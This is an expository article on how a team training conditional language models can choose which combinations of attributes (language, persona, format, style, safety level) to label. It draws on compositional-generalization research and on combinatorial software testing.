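# Which attribute combinations to label when training conditional language models

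## Conditional language models and their attribute combinations

A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or part of a word) given the text so far, and it produces text by choosing one token after another. A conditional language model has one more input: a condition that states what kind of text to produce. In the notation of Keskar, McCann and colleagues (2019), in *CTRL*, an ordinary model learns p(x), the probability of a text x, while a conditional model learns p(x|c), the probability of x under a condition c:

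p(x|c) = p(x₁|c) · p(x₂|x₁, c) · … · p(xₙ|x₁…xₙ₋₁, c)

Since c appears in every factor, a change of condition can alter the response from its first word onward.

Current assistants are usually conditioned on several properties at once. A user or developer may set the language, persona, format and level of caution. Each property is an attribute and each setting is a value, so German is a value of the attribute language. A combination has one value for each attribute, and a single response has to satisfy all of them. The number of combinations grows quickly as attributes are added. In ChatGPT, for example, users can choose the default personality or one of six others, including Professional, Quirky and Cynical. OpenAI's *Characteristics in ChatGPT* describes four further controls, for warmth, enthusiasm, headers and lists, and emojis. Each has three settings (more, less or default), according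 to Engadget's *You can now tweak how warm and enthusiastic ChatGPT's responses are*. Together, the seven personalities and four controls make 7 × 3⁴ = 567 combinations, not counting language.

A team that trains a conditional language model can pay people to write or compare responses under some attribute combinations, and relies on the model to generalize to the rest.

### How a condition reaches the model

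Ficler and Goldberg (2017), in *Controlling Linguistic Style Aspects in Neural Language Generation*, trained a recurrent neural network on about 2.8 million sentences from film reviews. They tagged each sentence with six properties: theme, sentiment, length, whether it was professional, whether it was personal, and whether it was descriptive. The tags came from review metadata and simple rules, such as counting a sentence as personal if it contained "I" or "my". Each value of a property had its own learned vector, and the network received the sentence's six vectors at every word. The values they list give 480 possible combinations.

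They also compared this shared model with separate models, each trained only on the sentences that matched one set of values. The separate models did better when there were few conditions and many matching sentences. Each added condition left fewer matching sentences, and the shared model overtook the separate ones. The basic argument for conditional models is that they can use what they learn from one combination for another.

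To test whether a model can combine attributes that never appear together in its training data, Ficler and Goldberg deleted all 75,421 sentences that were both personal and about the plot, and retrained. The remaining data still included 336,567 sentences about plots and 477,738 personal ones. When they asked for the missing pair, every generated sentence was personal and 82.4 percent were about the plot, compared with 97.8 percent for a model trained on all the data. The model could therefore still generate a pair absent from its training data, though less reliably for the plot attribute. They tested only one pair and used word lists to judge success.

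Keskar and colleagues trained CTRL, a model with 1.63 billion parameters, on text with a control code in front of each passage. The code usually named the passage's source, such as Wikipedia, Reviews or Horror. Further codes could follow, so adding a rating to the code for reviews produced a favourable or a hostile review. The codes came from the structure of the collected text, so the team needed no human labelling. The paper gives little evidence on new combinations. It prints two samples, one that combines a diet forum's code with English–German translation and one that combines a politics forum's code with a French prompt. Both look plausible, but the paper gives no success rate for mixed codes.

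Ordinary sentences have since largely replaced control codes. Unlike a fixed list of codes, they can express conditions that nobody planned for. System messages arrived with ChatGPT in 2022 and are now standard across deployed models, according to *Compliance, Capability, and Conflict* (2026). A system message, or system prompt, is a block of instructions placed before the user's message. OpenAI's *Shaping your agent’s personality* describes such instructions as a guide to tone, level of detail and style. The system prompt for one retired ChatGPT persona began by calling the model an "unapologetically nerdy, playful and wise AI mentor", according to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026).

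A third method uses learned tokens, which are vectors that don't correspond to any word and that training adjusts until they produce the desired attribute. *Benchmarking and Improving Compositional Generalization of Multi-aspect Controllable Text Generation* (Zhong, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes methods that train a separate prefix of these vectors for each attribute. In *Seen to Unseen*, Zeng, Zhao and colleagues (2023) generate the vectors from the requested attributes and add a training penalty meant to keep different attributes apart, so that the vectors still work in new combinations.

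### What the training data teach

A conditional language model learns what a condition means, whatever its form, from two kinds of data. Instruction data pair a prompt and condition with a response to imitate, while preference data pair them with at least two responses and a label for the better one.

In *Aligning to Thousands of Preferences via System Message Generalization*, Lee, Park and colleagues (2024) used GPT-4 Turbo to help build the Multifaceted Collection, which contains both examples to imitate and preference pairs. It starts from about 66,000 user instructions. Each instruction has three system messages describing different preferences, and each message has its own response, which gives 197,000 examples to imitate. Each preference pair uses one system message, with the response written for it as the preferred answer and a response written for one of the other two messages as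 the rejected answer. The model has to learn that the rejected answer, which may be perfectly good, is worse only under the stated condition. *SyRuP* (2026), a method for improving how closely models follow system prompts, trains on the same pairs.

Supervised fine-tuning is the usual way to use instruction data. The developer starts with a model pretrained on a large body of general text and adjusts its weights to raise the probability of each token in the example response, given the prompt and condition.

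Direct preference optimization (DPO) is a common way to use preference data. Earlier methods first trained a separate reward model on the labels and then ran reinforcement learning against it. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed that one loss function can do both jobs. With the condition c written out beside the prompt x, each response y has an implicit reward

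r(y) = β · log( π(y|x, c) / π₀(y|x, c) )

where π is the model in training, π₀ is a frozen copy from before this stage, and β sets how strongly training holds the two together. The loss for one labelled pair is −log σ( r(preferred) − r(rejected) ), where σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Each update makes the preferred response likelier and the rejected one less likely, and the update is larger when the model currently ranks the pair the wrong way round.

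Both methods change weights that all combinations share, so a label given under one combination can alter behaviour under others. For example, OpenAI used a reward meant for the Nerdy persona and applied it during reinforcement learning only when that persona was active. The reward happened to favour metaphors about goblins and other creatures, and mentions of goblins rose by nearly the same proportion with and without the Nerdy prompt.

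How far a trained behaviour spreads to other prompts varies a good deal. In *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned 120 models, covering four behaviours, 15 system prompts and two base models. They trained each model under one prompt and tested it under others. The more the training prompt's internal representation differed from that of the default prompt, the less the behaviour spread (the correlation was 0.72 for one base model and 0.59 for the other). Both base models are small, with 4 and 8 billion parameters, and the difference in representation explains only part of the variation. The results suggest that behaviour labelled only under the default persona may carry over to most personas, including some where it is unwelcome, while labels given under an unusual persona may do little for the others.

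### The running example: 18,000 combinations

A team might want its assistant to support 20 languages, 10 personas, 6 formats, 5 styles and 3 safety levels. Here, persona means the role the model speaks in, style means its register, and safety level means how much it may tell a given audience about hazardous things. These attributes have only 44 values in total, but 20 × 10 × 6 × 5 × 3 = 18,000 combinations. Adding a sixth attribute with four values would raise the number of combinations to 72,000. Even with five attributes, 50 labelled responses per combination would come to 900,000, and labels cost more in some languages than in others. If the team labelled 900 of the 18,000 combinations, 95 percent would have no labels.

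The table shows one prompt, "How do I get mould off a bathroom wall?", answered under two of the 18,000.

| Attribute | One combination | Another combination |
|---|---|---|
| Language | English | German |
| Persona | Patient tutor | Building surveyor |
| Format | Numbered list | Single paragraph |
| Style | Casual | Formal |
| Safety level | Child | Professional |
| Response | Let's take it step by step! 1. Open the window and pop some gloves on. 2. Scrub the spot with warm water and washing-up liquid. 3. Dry it well, or it'll come back. If it needs anything stronger, grab a grown-up. | Als Gutachter rate ich Ihnen: Lüften Sie den Raum und tragen Sie Handschuhe. Wischen Sie die Stelle mit 70-prozentigem Alkohol ab und halten Sie offene Flammen fern. |

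The second response translates as "As a surveyor I advise you to air the room and wear gloves. Wipe the area with 70 percent alcohol and keep naked flames away." Each response would be wrong under the other's condition, and at the child safety level the mistake could do harm.

### Filling in the fourth cell

Suppose the team's data vary in language and formality but include only formal English, formal German and casual English. The team hopes the model will still produce casual German when a user asks for it.

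| | English | German |
|---|---|---|
| Formal | Please send me the report. | Bitte schicken Sie mir den Bericht. |
| Casual | Send me the report, yeah? | (held out) |

Casual German is a held-out combination, meaning that it is absent from training although casual and German each appear there in other combinations. Compositional generalization means correct behaviour on held-out combinations. The general rule from Zhong and colleagues divides all combinations into a trained set and a held-out set that do not overlap, and requires every value in the held-out set to also occur in the trained set.

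A German speaker would fill the empty cell with something like "Schick mir mal den Bericht", dropping the polite pronoun "Sie" and changing the verb form. The two English sentences don't differ in this way because English does not mark formality through pronouns or verb forms. The effect of style therefore depends on the language, which makes this an interaction. Products have to handle such interactions. For example, OpenAI says that ChatGPT's Professional personality uses forms suited to the workplace in languages whose conjugations mark formality.

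Suppose, for illustration, that sentences average 22 words in formal English, 18 in formal German and 12 in casual English. If style and language do not interact, casual style shortens sentences by ten words in both languages, so casual German should average 18 − 10 = 8 words. If casual German actually averages 11, the interaction is 11 − 8 = 3 words. The three trained combinations are consistent with either average. Labeling more examples of them would give more precise estimates of their own averages but would not determine the fourth.

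How a model handles a combination missing from its fine-tuning data depends on either an assumption about how the attributes combine, whose formal conditions come later, or knowledge the model already has. Large models have usually been trained on plenty of casual German before fine-tuning starts. A held-out combination in this setting is therefore one that the team's own data lack, and a correct answer may come as much from pretraining as from recombination. Pretraining helps with casual German, but much less with a language that has little text online or a persona the team has invented.

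### Three meanings of "unseen"

Research papers report results on "unseen" conditions, but the term has at least three meanings. An unseen condition may be a new combination of values that each appeared in training, like the casual German example above. It may include a value that never appeared in training, such as a twenty-first language. Or it may set more attributes at once than any training example did.

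In *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following*, Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues (2025) studied values that training never included. IFEval, a widely used benchmark, tests 25 types of constraint that a program can check, such as limits on length. The paper adds 58 new types. The open model TÜLU-3-8B scored 82.4 on IFEval and 28.9 on the new set. After reinforcement learning on a broader range of constraints, none of them from the new set, the scores were 92.2 and 45.9. Some of the gap between the two sets reflects difficulty, since the researchers deliberately chose demanding constraints (one asks for two statements to every question). Another experiment gives a cleaner comparison because it changes only the numbers inside a familiar constraint. For example, models trained on limits of 20 to 40 sentences and tested on limits of 1 to 20 scored consistently lower than models trained on the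 tested range.

Writing conditions as sentences can reduce this problem, because a new value comes with its own description. Lee and colleagues trained a model on their collection, and in human comparisons using system messages that expressed new preferences, it matched or beat Mistral 7B Instruct 75.2 percent of the time. However, each message combines several preferences, so this figure doesn't separate how well the model handles new values from how well it handles new combinations.

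Setting more attributes at once is harder even when every value is familiar. Vasileva (2026), in *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once*, gave 15 models between one and twelve constraints in a single prompt. With eight, the models met any given constraint about 41 percent of the time and all eight only 5.7 percent of the time. Failures were nearly independent, so the chance of meeting every constraint is roughly the product of the separate chances. That rate fell below half at seven constraints for GPT-5.5, the strongest model tested, and at three or fewer for twelve of the fifteen models. Newer models will probably handle more constraints, but the multiplication applies to them too. In the running example, a model that gets each of the five attributes right 95 percent of the time, independently, gets all five right only 77 percent of the time. A low score on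 a held-out combination therefore shows a failure to recombine only if trained combinations with the same number of attributes score higher.

Vasileva varied the number of constraints in the prompt but did not change how models were trained. *Can Models Learn Skill Composition from Examples?* (2024) changed the training by fine-tuning models on short texts that combined one to three language skills. The models became better at combining four or five skills, even when the skills came from categories kept out of the fine-tuning data. So training aimed at one kind of unseen condition can help with another.

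Test results transfer less well. A new combination can fail because its attributes interact, a new value because the model hasn't learned what it requires, and a long list of attributes because small error rates multiply. A good score on a test for one of these causes is little evidence about the others. Even tests meant to measure compositional generalization disagree with each other. In *The Validity of Evaluation Results*, Sun, Williams and Hupkes (2023) ranked six modelling approaches on 18 ways of dividing data into training and test sets. The average correlation between two rankings was 0.22, where 1 would mean the same order, compared with 0.76 when they repeated the same test with different random seeds. Only 10 of 153 pairs of tests agreed closely. The models were small and older, and most of the tasks involved turning sentences into formal queries, so the exact figures may not apply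 to today's assistants, but the result of one test is probably still a poor substitute for running another.

A team's own data can also mix up the three kinds. If annotators label responses with only language and style specified, and users later set all five attributes, every full request is both a new combination and a longer list than any in training. The team could not tell from a poor result which of the two to fix.

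## When a few labelled combinations can be enough

A team can leave casual German unlabelled if casual style changes German responses the same way it changes English ones. If that held for every attribute, the team would need labels for each value but not for each combination. Whether it holds depends on how strongly the attributes interact and on whether the model represents their values separately.

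### Counting what the labels must determine

The simplest description of how attributes combine is an additive model, which has a baseline and one term per value:

score = baseline + language + persona + format + style + safety level

The score can be any measurable property of a response, such as its length or a grader's rating. One value of each attribute is the reference and has a term of zero, so 20 languages need 19 terms. The running example therefore has 1 + 19 + 9 + 5 + 4 + 2 = 40 parameters. These parameters describe the responses the team wants and are separate from the language model's billions of weights.

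Adding interactions quickly raises the number of parameters. Language and persona alone need 19 × 9 = 171 interaction terms, and the other nine pairs of attributes need 346, which brings the total to 557. Adding three-way interactions raises it to 3,542. A model with interactions of every order has 18,000 parameters, one for each combination, so labels for one combination provide no information about any other.

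A team can determine every parameter only if it labels at least as many different combinations as the model has parameters. The additive model needs 40 combinations, or 0.2 percent of the total, and the model with two-way interactions needs 557, or about 3 percent. The 900 combinations labelled in the earlier example could therefore be enough to determine every two-way interaction, if the team chose them well and interactions among three or more attributes didn't matter.

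### An interaction that the trained combinations cannot reveal

Suppose the team measures technical terms per 100 words for two personas and two safety levels. It has labels for three of the four combinations:

| | Professional | Child |
|---|---|---|
| Patient tutor | 4 | 1 |
| Building surveyor | 8 | (held out) |

The baseline is a tutor speaking to a professional, who uses 4 technical terms. The surveyor persona adds 4 terms and the child level removes 3, so if the effects are additive, a surveyor speaking to a child would use 4 + 4 − 3 = 5. If annotators would also write responses with 5 technical terms for this fourth combination, there is no interaction and the team can skip labelling it.

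But the team may want a surveyor to speak to a child as simply as a tutor does. The right figure is then 1, and the interaction is 1 − 5 = −4. As with casual German, the team could not learn which case it faces from extra labels for the three trained combinations. Safety rules often create interactions like this, because a limit that applies to every persona cancels differences that the personas would otherwise make.

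Attributes that interact on one scale may be additive on another, such as the logarithm. Moving from professional to child lowers the tutor's figure from 4 terms to 1, which is a fall of 3 terms, or three quarters. Subtracting 3 terms from the surveyor's 8 gives 5, while reducing the 8 by three quarters gives 2.

To judge whether two attributes can be learned separately, a team can label all four corners for a few pairs of values and compute

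interaction = (surveyor, child) − (surveyor, professional) − (tutor, child) + (tutor, professional)

If individual responses have a standard deviation of s and each corner has m labels, the standard error of this figure is 2s/√m. With 50 labels per corner it is 0.28s, so noise would hide an interaction much smaller than half a standard deviation.

*When does compositional structure yield compositional generalization?* (Lippl and Stachenfeld, 2024) analyses how kernel models handle held-out combinations. These models predict from similarity to the training examples and approximate some neural networks. The analysis assumes that the similarity of two inputs depends only on how many values they share. With two attributes, a kernel model can fit any interaction among its trained pairs, but on a held-out pair it can only add what it learned about each value. With three or more attributes, it can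 also use what it learned about pairs of values that appeared in other combinations. For example, a model trained on casual German from a tutor can apply what it learned about casual German to a surveyor.

### How many combinations the theory requires

Mahajan, Pezeshki and colleagues (2024), in *Compositional Risk Minimization*, proved that additive structure can determine whole probability distributions as well as averages. They assumed that the probability of an input x under a combination c has the form

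p(x|c) = exp( −E₁(x, c₁) − … − Eₖ(x, cₖ) ) / Z(c)

Each energy E measures how poorly x fits one value, and Z(c) makes the probabilities sum to one. The energies can be almost arbitrarily complex functions of x, but each may depend on only one value.

The proof writes each combination as a list of zeros and ones, with a one for every value present. In this notation, casual German equals casual English plus formal German minus formal English, because the surplus values cancel. The energies combine in the same way, which gives

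p(x|casual German) ∝ p(x|casual English) · p(x|formal German) / p(x|formal English)

A model of this form that fits the three trained combinations exactly must therefore also be right about the fourth.

The same cancellation works for k attributes with n values each. The team labels one anchor combination and every combination that differs from it in a single attribute, which makes 1 + k(n−1) combinations. It can then build any other combination by adding the single changes and subtracting the surplus copies of the anchor. Mahajan and colleagues worked through the two-attribute case, and *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models* (Uselis, Dittadi and Oh, 2026) states the general count. Five attributes with 20 values each would need 96 of 3.2 million combinations. In the running example, where the attributes have different numbers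 of values, the count is 40, the same as the number of additive parameters.

Choosing combinations at random requires more of them. Mahajan and colleagues proved that, for k attributes with n values each, 2c(kn + n log n) random draws are enough with a probability above 1 − 1/c when n is large. For five attributes with 20 values each and a probability of 90 percent, that is about 3,200 draws. They also proved that the guarantee cannot extend to combinations that this kind of addition and subtraction does not reach.

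That limit can matter more than the number of labels. Suppose a team supports 20 languages and 10 personas. It labels ten languages with five of the personas, and the other ten languages with the other five personas. This covers 100 of the 200 pairs, but the team can't predict any of the rest, because a difference between the two blocks could come from the languages or from the personas. Labelling one more pair, with a language from one block and a persona from the other, would separate the two effects and determine the remaining 99 pairs. The team could have determined all 200 pairs with only 29 labelled pairs, if those pairs had linked all the languages and personas together.

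*A Spectral Theory of Compositional Learning* (Rydel, 2026) reports a similar effect in small linear networks that learned relations between invented entities. The training facts left one rule undetermined. After 2,000 further passes through the same facts, two-layer networks answered 3.2 percent of held-out questions correctly. Networks that also received one linking fact answered all of them correctly. The rules in these artificial worlds were additive by design, so the experiment shows how a missing link affects accuracy but not how often real attributes are additive.

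The proof by Mahajan and colleagues requires few labelled combinations, but it is difficult to apply to text. To score "Schick mir mal den Bericht" as casual German, the formula needs the probability of this German sentence under both English conditions. Mahajan and colleagues assume that every input is possible under every condition and that the model fits all these probabilities exactly. Real training data contain almost no German responses to requests for English, so the model has little basis for estimating the ratio of the two probabilities. Its estimate then depends on how it represents language and style internally.

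#### When representations add up

A network represents each input internally as a vector, a list of numbers. These vectors factor linearly if each is the sum of one vector per attribute value, such as one for German and one for casual. *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?* (Uselis, Dittadi and Oh, 2025) proves a result for two attributes with n values each. If the vectors factor linearly, two trained combinations per value are enough for a linear classifier to recognize both values in every held-out combination.

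This again follows from subtraction, since formal German minus formal English leaves the difference between German and English. A chain of such differences gives all the value vectors, apart from a shift that cancels when they are added. Each held-out combination is then located at the sum of its value vectors. The proof also assumes that the value vectors are as independent as possible, spanning 2n − 1 dimensions, so that the classifier can separate the two attributes.

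With 20 values per attribute, 40 trained combinations would cover the other 360. The 40 must be linked through shared values, since separate blocks would leave the same ambiguity as in the language and persona example. Additivity requires only 39 combinations, so if the 40 form a single loop, the extra one provides a small check on whether the vectors are additive.

#### When a task divides into steps

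*Task Generalization With AutoRegressive Compositional Structure* (Abedsoltan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) studies tasks made of T steps, with D possible operations at each step. There are Dᵀ such tasks, but D ln(100DT) randomly chosen training tasks are enough for an ideal learner to fail on an unseen task at most 2 percent of the time. With T = 5 and D = 20, that is about 184 of 3.2 million tasks.

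The proof has two stages. During training, the learner sees the output of every step and can identify each operation separately, so each one needs to appear only once at each step. The chance that D ln(100DT) random tasks miss a particular operation at a particular step is at most 1/(100DT). There are DT pairs of operation and step, so the chance of missing at least one is at most 1 percent. For a new task, the learner uses a few worked examples to decide which of the D known operations applies at each step. The theorem assumes that each training task has unlimited examples and that the operations' outputs differ enough to tell apart.

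The same words in a response usually have to fit its language, persona and style, so these attributes don't divide naturally into steps. The theorem fits better when a system writes a plain answer, restyles it and then translates it, provided that training includes the intermediate versions.

Experiments on parity puzzles show how much those intermediate versions matter. In each puzzle, the model must work out whether the number of ones at certain secret positions in a string of zeros and ones is odd. Abedsoltan and colleagues trained a transformer, the type of network behind current language models, on about 122 puzzles with 15 positions, seven of them secret. When training showed the running answer after each secret position, the transformer solved the remaining 6,300 or so puzzles with over 95 percent accuracy. In a smaller version without running answers, accuracy on new puzzles stayed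 close to chance however many puzzles the team used for training.

The choice of training tasks also mattered. In puzzles with three secret positions, the researchers removed every task that used positions 4 and 6 together, and the model still scored 96.2 percent on those tasks. When they removed every task with position 5 as the second secret position, the model scored 45.6 percent on the removed tasks, about chance, even though it had trained on tasks with position 5 elsewhere in the sequence. A model may therefore fail on a familiar value when that value appears in an unfamiliar role. By analogy, training examples with German prompts may be a poor substitute for examples with German responses.

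### What networks learn from images

The theorems assume additive structure, but a network has to learn it. Uselis and colleagues tested this in 2025 by training image classifiers from scratch on pairs of attributes such as colour and shape. With three values per attribute and two trained combinations per value, accuracy was nearly perfect on trained combinations and fell by 27 to 95 percent on held-out ones. In every data set, accuracy on at least one attribute fell much less, by 3 to 17 percent. The researchers used the test data to choose the best version of each model, so an ordinary developer should expect somewhat worse results.

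More images of the same combinations barely helped. When the team increased the training set from 7,500 to 30,000 images but kept one combination per value, accuracy on held-out combinations still fell by 60 to 80 percent. Adding combinations while keeping the number of images fixed helped much more. When fewer than about 10 percent of combinations appeared in training, accuracy on the rest was close to chance. When 25 to 75 percent appeared, accuracy reached 60 to 80 percent. Above 75 percent coverage, accuracy passed 90 percent on most data sets, and the internal vectors were strongly additive.

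Under the theorem, two combinations per value are enough once the vectors combine by addition. The networks needed far more combinations to reach that state, so these results do not contradict the theorem. Pretraining supplies part of this additive structure. With two combinations per value, the best pretrained image model on each data set recognized at least one attribute with over 90 percent accuracy, but other attributes remained difficult.

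Uselis and colleagues (2026) measured this structure in several families of pretrained image models. Sums of value vectors explained 40 to 60 percent of the relevant variation between images, compared with 12 to 42 percent for a random baseline. Models with more additive vectors were also more accurate on held-out combinations. The paper proves that additive structure is necessary, but only when each attribute has two values, a linear classifier reads the vectors, and its predictions must stay the same whichever permitted set of combinations it trains on.

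A network may not fully follow an additive rule even when the rule is correct. Lippl and Stachenfeld gave models pairs of symbols with hidden values from −4 to 4 and trained them to output the sum. If every training pair includes a zero and a fifth of the model's representation encodes specific pairs, their formula predicts that answers on new pairs will be two thirds of the correct size. Part of each answer is tied to the memorized training pairs, so it is missing when the pair is new. With five training values instead of the single zero, the predicted answers rise to about nine tenths of the correct size. Image networks showed the same shrinkage. A similar effect in a language model might produce casual German that is less casual than the team intended, though Lippl and Stachenfeld did not test language models.

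Uneven data caused a worse failure in another task, where a context symbol determined which of two features gave the correct answer. When the training set left out so many combinations that the context alone predicted two thirds of the answers, image networks relied on the context and scored below chance on the held-out cases. When fewer combinations were missing, they scored above chance. A labelled set in which one persona nearly always comes with one format could encourage a similar shortcut.

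*Scalable Evaluation and Neural Models for Compositional Generalization* (2025) found that some attribute pairs, such as size and height in one image collection, were consistently harder than others across models. The paper suggests that interactions may be the cause but doesn't test this. An average over all held-out combinations can hide the difficulty of such a pair.

### Attributes missing from the description

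The classifiers in these studies recognize attributes, whereas a conditional language model has to produce them. *What Drives Compositional Generalization in Visual Generative Models?* (Farid, Sahay and colleagues, 2025) compared image generators on new combinations. In one experiment, models were trained on four of the eight combinations of gender, hair colour and smile, then prompted for the other four. A diffusion model, which turns noise into an image by predicting continuous numbers, produced convincing faces. MaskGIT, which fills in an image by choosing from a fixed set of codes, often produced distorted ones.

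The researchers then changed one component at a time. The large improvement came from replacing the choice among codes with a prediction of continuous values. Neither the way the model compressed images nor the way it filled in hidden parts explained the difference. Adding a second, continuous training objective to MaskGIT recovered part of the lost performance.

Language models also choose from a fixed set of tokens, but there is little direct evidence that the finding applies to them. Farid and colleagues trained a small Llama 3.2 model on two rules of a card game separately and tested it on both together. It solved 12.33 percent of problems when its intermediate reasoning used continuous vectors and 4.87 percent when it used words. Both scores are low, and the researchers call the result preliminary. Ficler and Goldberg's network also chose words from a fixed vocabulary, yet most of the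 time it could produce a pair of attributes that was missing from its training data.

Incomplete descriptions are a more immediate concern for a labelling team. Farid and colleagues trained the diffusion model on simple shapes with three attributes and deleted each attribute from the description with 10 percent probability. About 73 percent of descriptions remained complete, yet the model typically failed on some new combinations, even though every test description was complete. Replacing exact values with broad categories, such as "red" for a precise hue, also made results less reliable, and doing both made them the least reliable. The pattern was the same when text prompts described the attributes.

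The sentence lengths from the earlier German example show how leaving out an attribute causes errors. Formal English averaged 22 words, casual English 12 and formal German 18. Suppose that half of the English examples are formal, all the German ones are formal, and nobody records style. English then averages 17 words and German 18, so German appears to make sentences one word longer. If style is recorded, formal sentences can be compared directly, and the German ones are four words shorter. Without style labels, part of the effect of formality is counted as an effect of language, and this error will also affect the model's output when a user requests casual German.

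A team should record every attribute of every labelled response, including those that nobody chose deliberately. For example, if all the German annotators happen to write formally, their responses should be tagged as formal. The team can often add missing tags later with rules or a classifier, as Ficler and Goldberg did for film reviews.

### How far the results carry over to text

Most of these experiments used small networks trained from scratch on images or symbols. They show that a lack of variety can cause failures that more examples don't fix, and there is no obvious reason why this wouldn't apply to language models. But their numerical thresholds are a poor guide, because a pretrained language model has already been trained on text that combines many languages, styles and formats. A team probably doesn't need to label 75 percent of combinations.

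Mahajan and colleagues ran a closer test with text classifiers. They used MultiNLI, a set of sentence pairs, which they grouped by logical relation and by whether negation words were present. They removed one group at a time from training and measured test accuracy on the worst group. With ordinary training, worst-group accuracy was 7.5 percent, compared with 68.0 percent when no group was missing. A classifier with additive energies and a correction for missing groups reached 58.7 percent, although it fell to 31.0 percent for the most difficult omission. On CivilComments, a set of online comments, removing a group lowered worst-group accuracy under ordinary training only from 61.0 to 55.9 percent, so the damage depends heavily on the data. Average accuracy also conceals the damage, since ordinary training on MultiNLI still averaged 68.4 percent when its worst group was at 7.5 percent.

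Guo, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Compositionality of Classic and State-of-the-Art Embeddings*, tested whether a sentence's vector is roughly the sum of vectors for the concepts in it. They took 2,458 sentences from dialogues about tasks such as finding a film, with labels for concepts like location and genre. For each of 90 combinations of concepts, they predicted the average sentence vector from the other 89 and compared it with the real one. In the models they compared across training stages and layers, additive structure grew stronger later in training and in deeper layers, then weakened near the top layer. Idioms and sarcasm are natural exceptions, because their meaning isn't the sum of their parts. The concepts were topics rather than styles or personas, but a team could run the same check on its own labelled responses. If a combination's vector is hard to predict from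 the others, its attributes may well interact.

Steps also help with text. Abedsoltan and colleagues trained transformers to translate single words through a chain of languages, such as English to French to German. After training on a few hundred chains, the transformers generalized to about a million. The number of training chains needed grew in proportion to chain length, faster than the theorem predicts, perhaps because errors accumulated from one translation to the next.

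*Evaluating Compositional Generalization in Transformers* (Pruthi, D'Amour and colleagues, 2026) shows that test accuracy can overstate generalization when test combinations have the same effect as combinations seen in training. The researchers trained small transformers on sequences of string operations, such as sorting the letters and keeping only the vowels. Models trained only on final answers seemed to generalize, but their accuracy fell nearly to zero once the researchers removed test sequences that had the same effect as a training sequence. Models that also learned the intermediate results still lost accuracy when operations appeared in different positions or pairs than in training.

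If a tutor and a surveyor would fill in a table of figures identically, a model trained on the tutor's tables will pass a test on the surveyor's without learning to combine role and format. A held-out combination therefore tests whether the model can combine attributes only if its correct response differs from what the trained combinations would produce.

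## Choosing which combinations to label

A team that can label only 900 of the 18,000 combinations could easily choose 900 that teach the model little. If they all had the same safety level, for example, they would contain no information about the other two levels. Software testers face a similar choice, because they can't run a program under every combination of its settings. They have methods for assessing a selection of combinations and for building a small one, and a labelling team can use both.

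### Measuring coverage

A combination of five attributes contains ten pairs of values, such as German with casual or casual with child. Cody, Lanus and colleagues (2022), in *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing*, define the t-way coverage of a data set D as

coverage(D) = |Dₜ| / |Uₜ|

Dₜ is the set of all groups of t values, each from a different attribute, that appear together somewhere in D. Uₜ is the set of all valid groups of that size. Vertical bars denote the number of members in a set. The running example has 44 single values, 683 pairs and 4,780 triples. The measure ignores frequency, so a pair with one label counts as much as a pair with a thousand.

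A second measure compares two data sets. The set-difference coverage of T relative to S is

difference(T, S) = |Tₜ \ Sₜ| / |Tₜ|

where Tₜ \ Sₜ contains the groups that appear in T but not in S. If T holds users' requests and S holds the labelled data, the result is the share of requested pairs that have no label. Suppose the labelled data cover 273 of the 683 pairs, or 40 percent. If users request only 300 pairs and 240 of those have labels, the difference is 60/300, or 20 percent, so the data fit actual use better than the plain coverage figure suggests. Swapping T and S gives the share of labelled pairs that nobody requests, here 33/273, or 12 percent.

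### Covering arrays and software failures

A covering array is a list of combinations, as short as possible, in which every group of t values appears at least once. It grew out of the orthogonal array, an experimental design tool in which every group appears equally often. Dropping the equal-frequency requirement makes much larger problems manageable. AT&T was using such methods to test software by the early 1990s. In LogiGear Magazine's interview *D. Richard Kuhn*, the computer scientist traces his interest to work on experimental design by a researcher at Bell Labs.

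Kuhn works at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which published a guide to the method, *Practical Combinatorial Testing* by Kuhn, Kacker and Lei (2010). The guide includes an example of a phone app that must run under 172,800 configurations of nine settings. A list of 29 configurations covers every pair of values, and a list of 137 covers every triple. The lists are short because each configuration covers 36 pairs at once.

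Testing small groups of settings makes sense only if small groups cause most failures. The guide collects evidence from six kinds of software, including medical devices, a web browser and a NASA database. A single setting triggered 17 to 68 percent of failures in the five cases with data. One or two settings accounted for 53 to 97 percent, and three or fewer accounted for 74 to 99 percent. No failure needed more than six. Kuhn's *Combinatorial Coverage Measurement* gives a typical two-setting example, in which a medical device failed when the altitude adjustment was 0 metres and the flow was below 2.2 litres per minute.

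Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo (2004), in *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing*, report that only 109 of 342 medical device recalls included enough detail to count the conditions behind each failure. They also explain that if no failure depends on more than t settings, testing every combination of t values is as good as testing everything, provided that each setting has few values and the order of events doesn't matter. Testing only pairs doesn't meet this standard, and NIST's *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance* recommends covering combinations of four to six values for strong assurance.

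### Does the evidence apply to trained models?

The pattern in software may come from how people write programs. In a sample of aircraft software in the NIST guide, 74 percent of branching conditions depended on one variable and 94 percent on at most two. A neural network has no such written conditions, and any attribute can affect any token. *TestifAI* (2026) notes that combinatorial testing assumes that small groups of variables cause most failures. It adds that deep learning researchers have used the method to produce varied tests but not to predict how interactions change a model's behaviour.

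Training a model can also require more examples of each pair of attribute values than testing a program does. One test can expose a fault, which a programmer can then fix for every input, but one labelled response in casual German may not teach a model to write casual German. A model may therefore fail to learn some pairs even if the labelled data covers all of them.

Cody and colleagues tested whether attribute pairs missing from the training data predict errors. They trained a network on 9,000 upright handwritten digits and tested it on rotated ones. Each image had four attributes: the digit, whether it contained a closed loop, its average brightness, and its region on a second network's map of the images. When the digits were rotated 45 degrees, accuracy was 49 percent on images whose pairs had all appeared in training and 18 percent on images with at least one new pair.

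The measure was less useful for whole data sets. As rotation increased from 15 to 90 degrees, accuracy fell from 95 to 17 percent, but the share of test pairs missing from training stayed between 5 and 10 percent. The reverse measure, the share of training pairs missing from the test images, rose steadily as accuracy fell. When the researchers left out the region attribute, coverage no longer correlated with error, because rotation hardly affects loops or brightness. Coverage can therefore help predict errors only if the listed attributes include whatever makes responses difficult. If casual German fails mainly on medical questions and the team doesn't record topics, they could cover every combination of language and style and still miss the problem.

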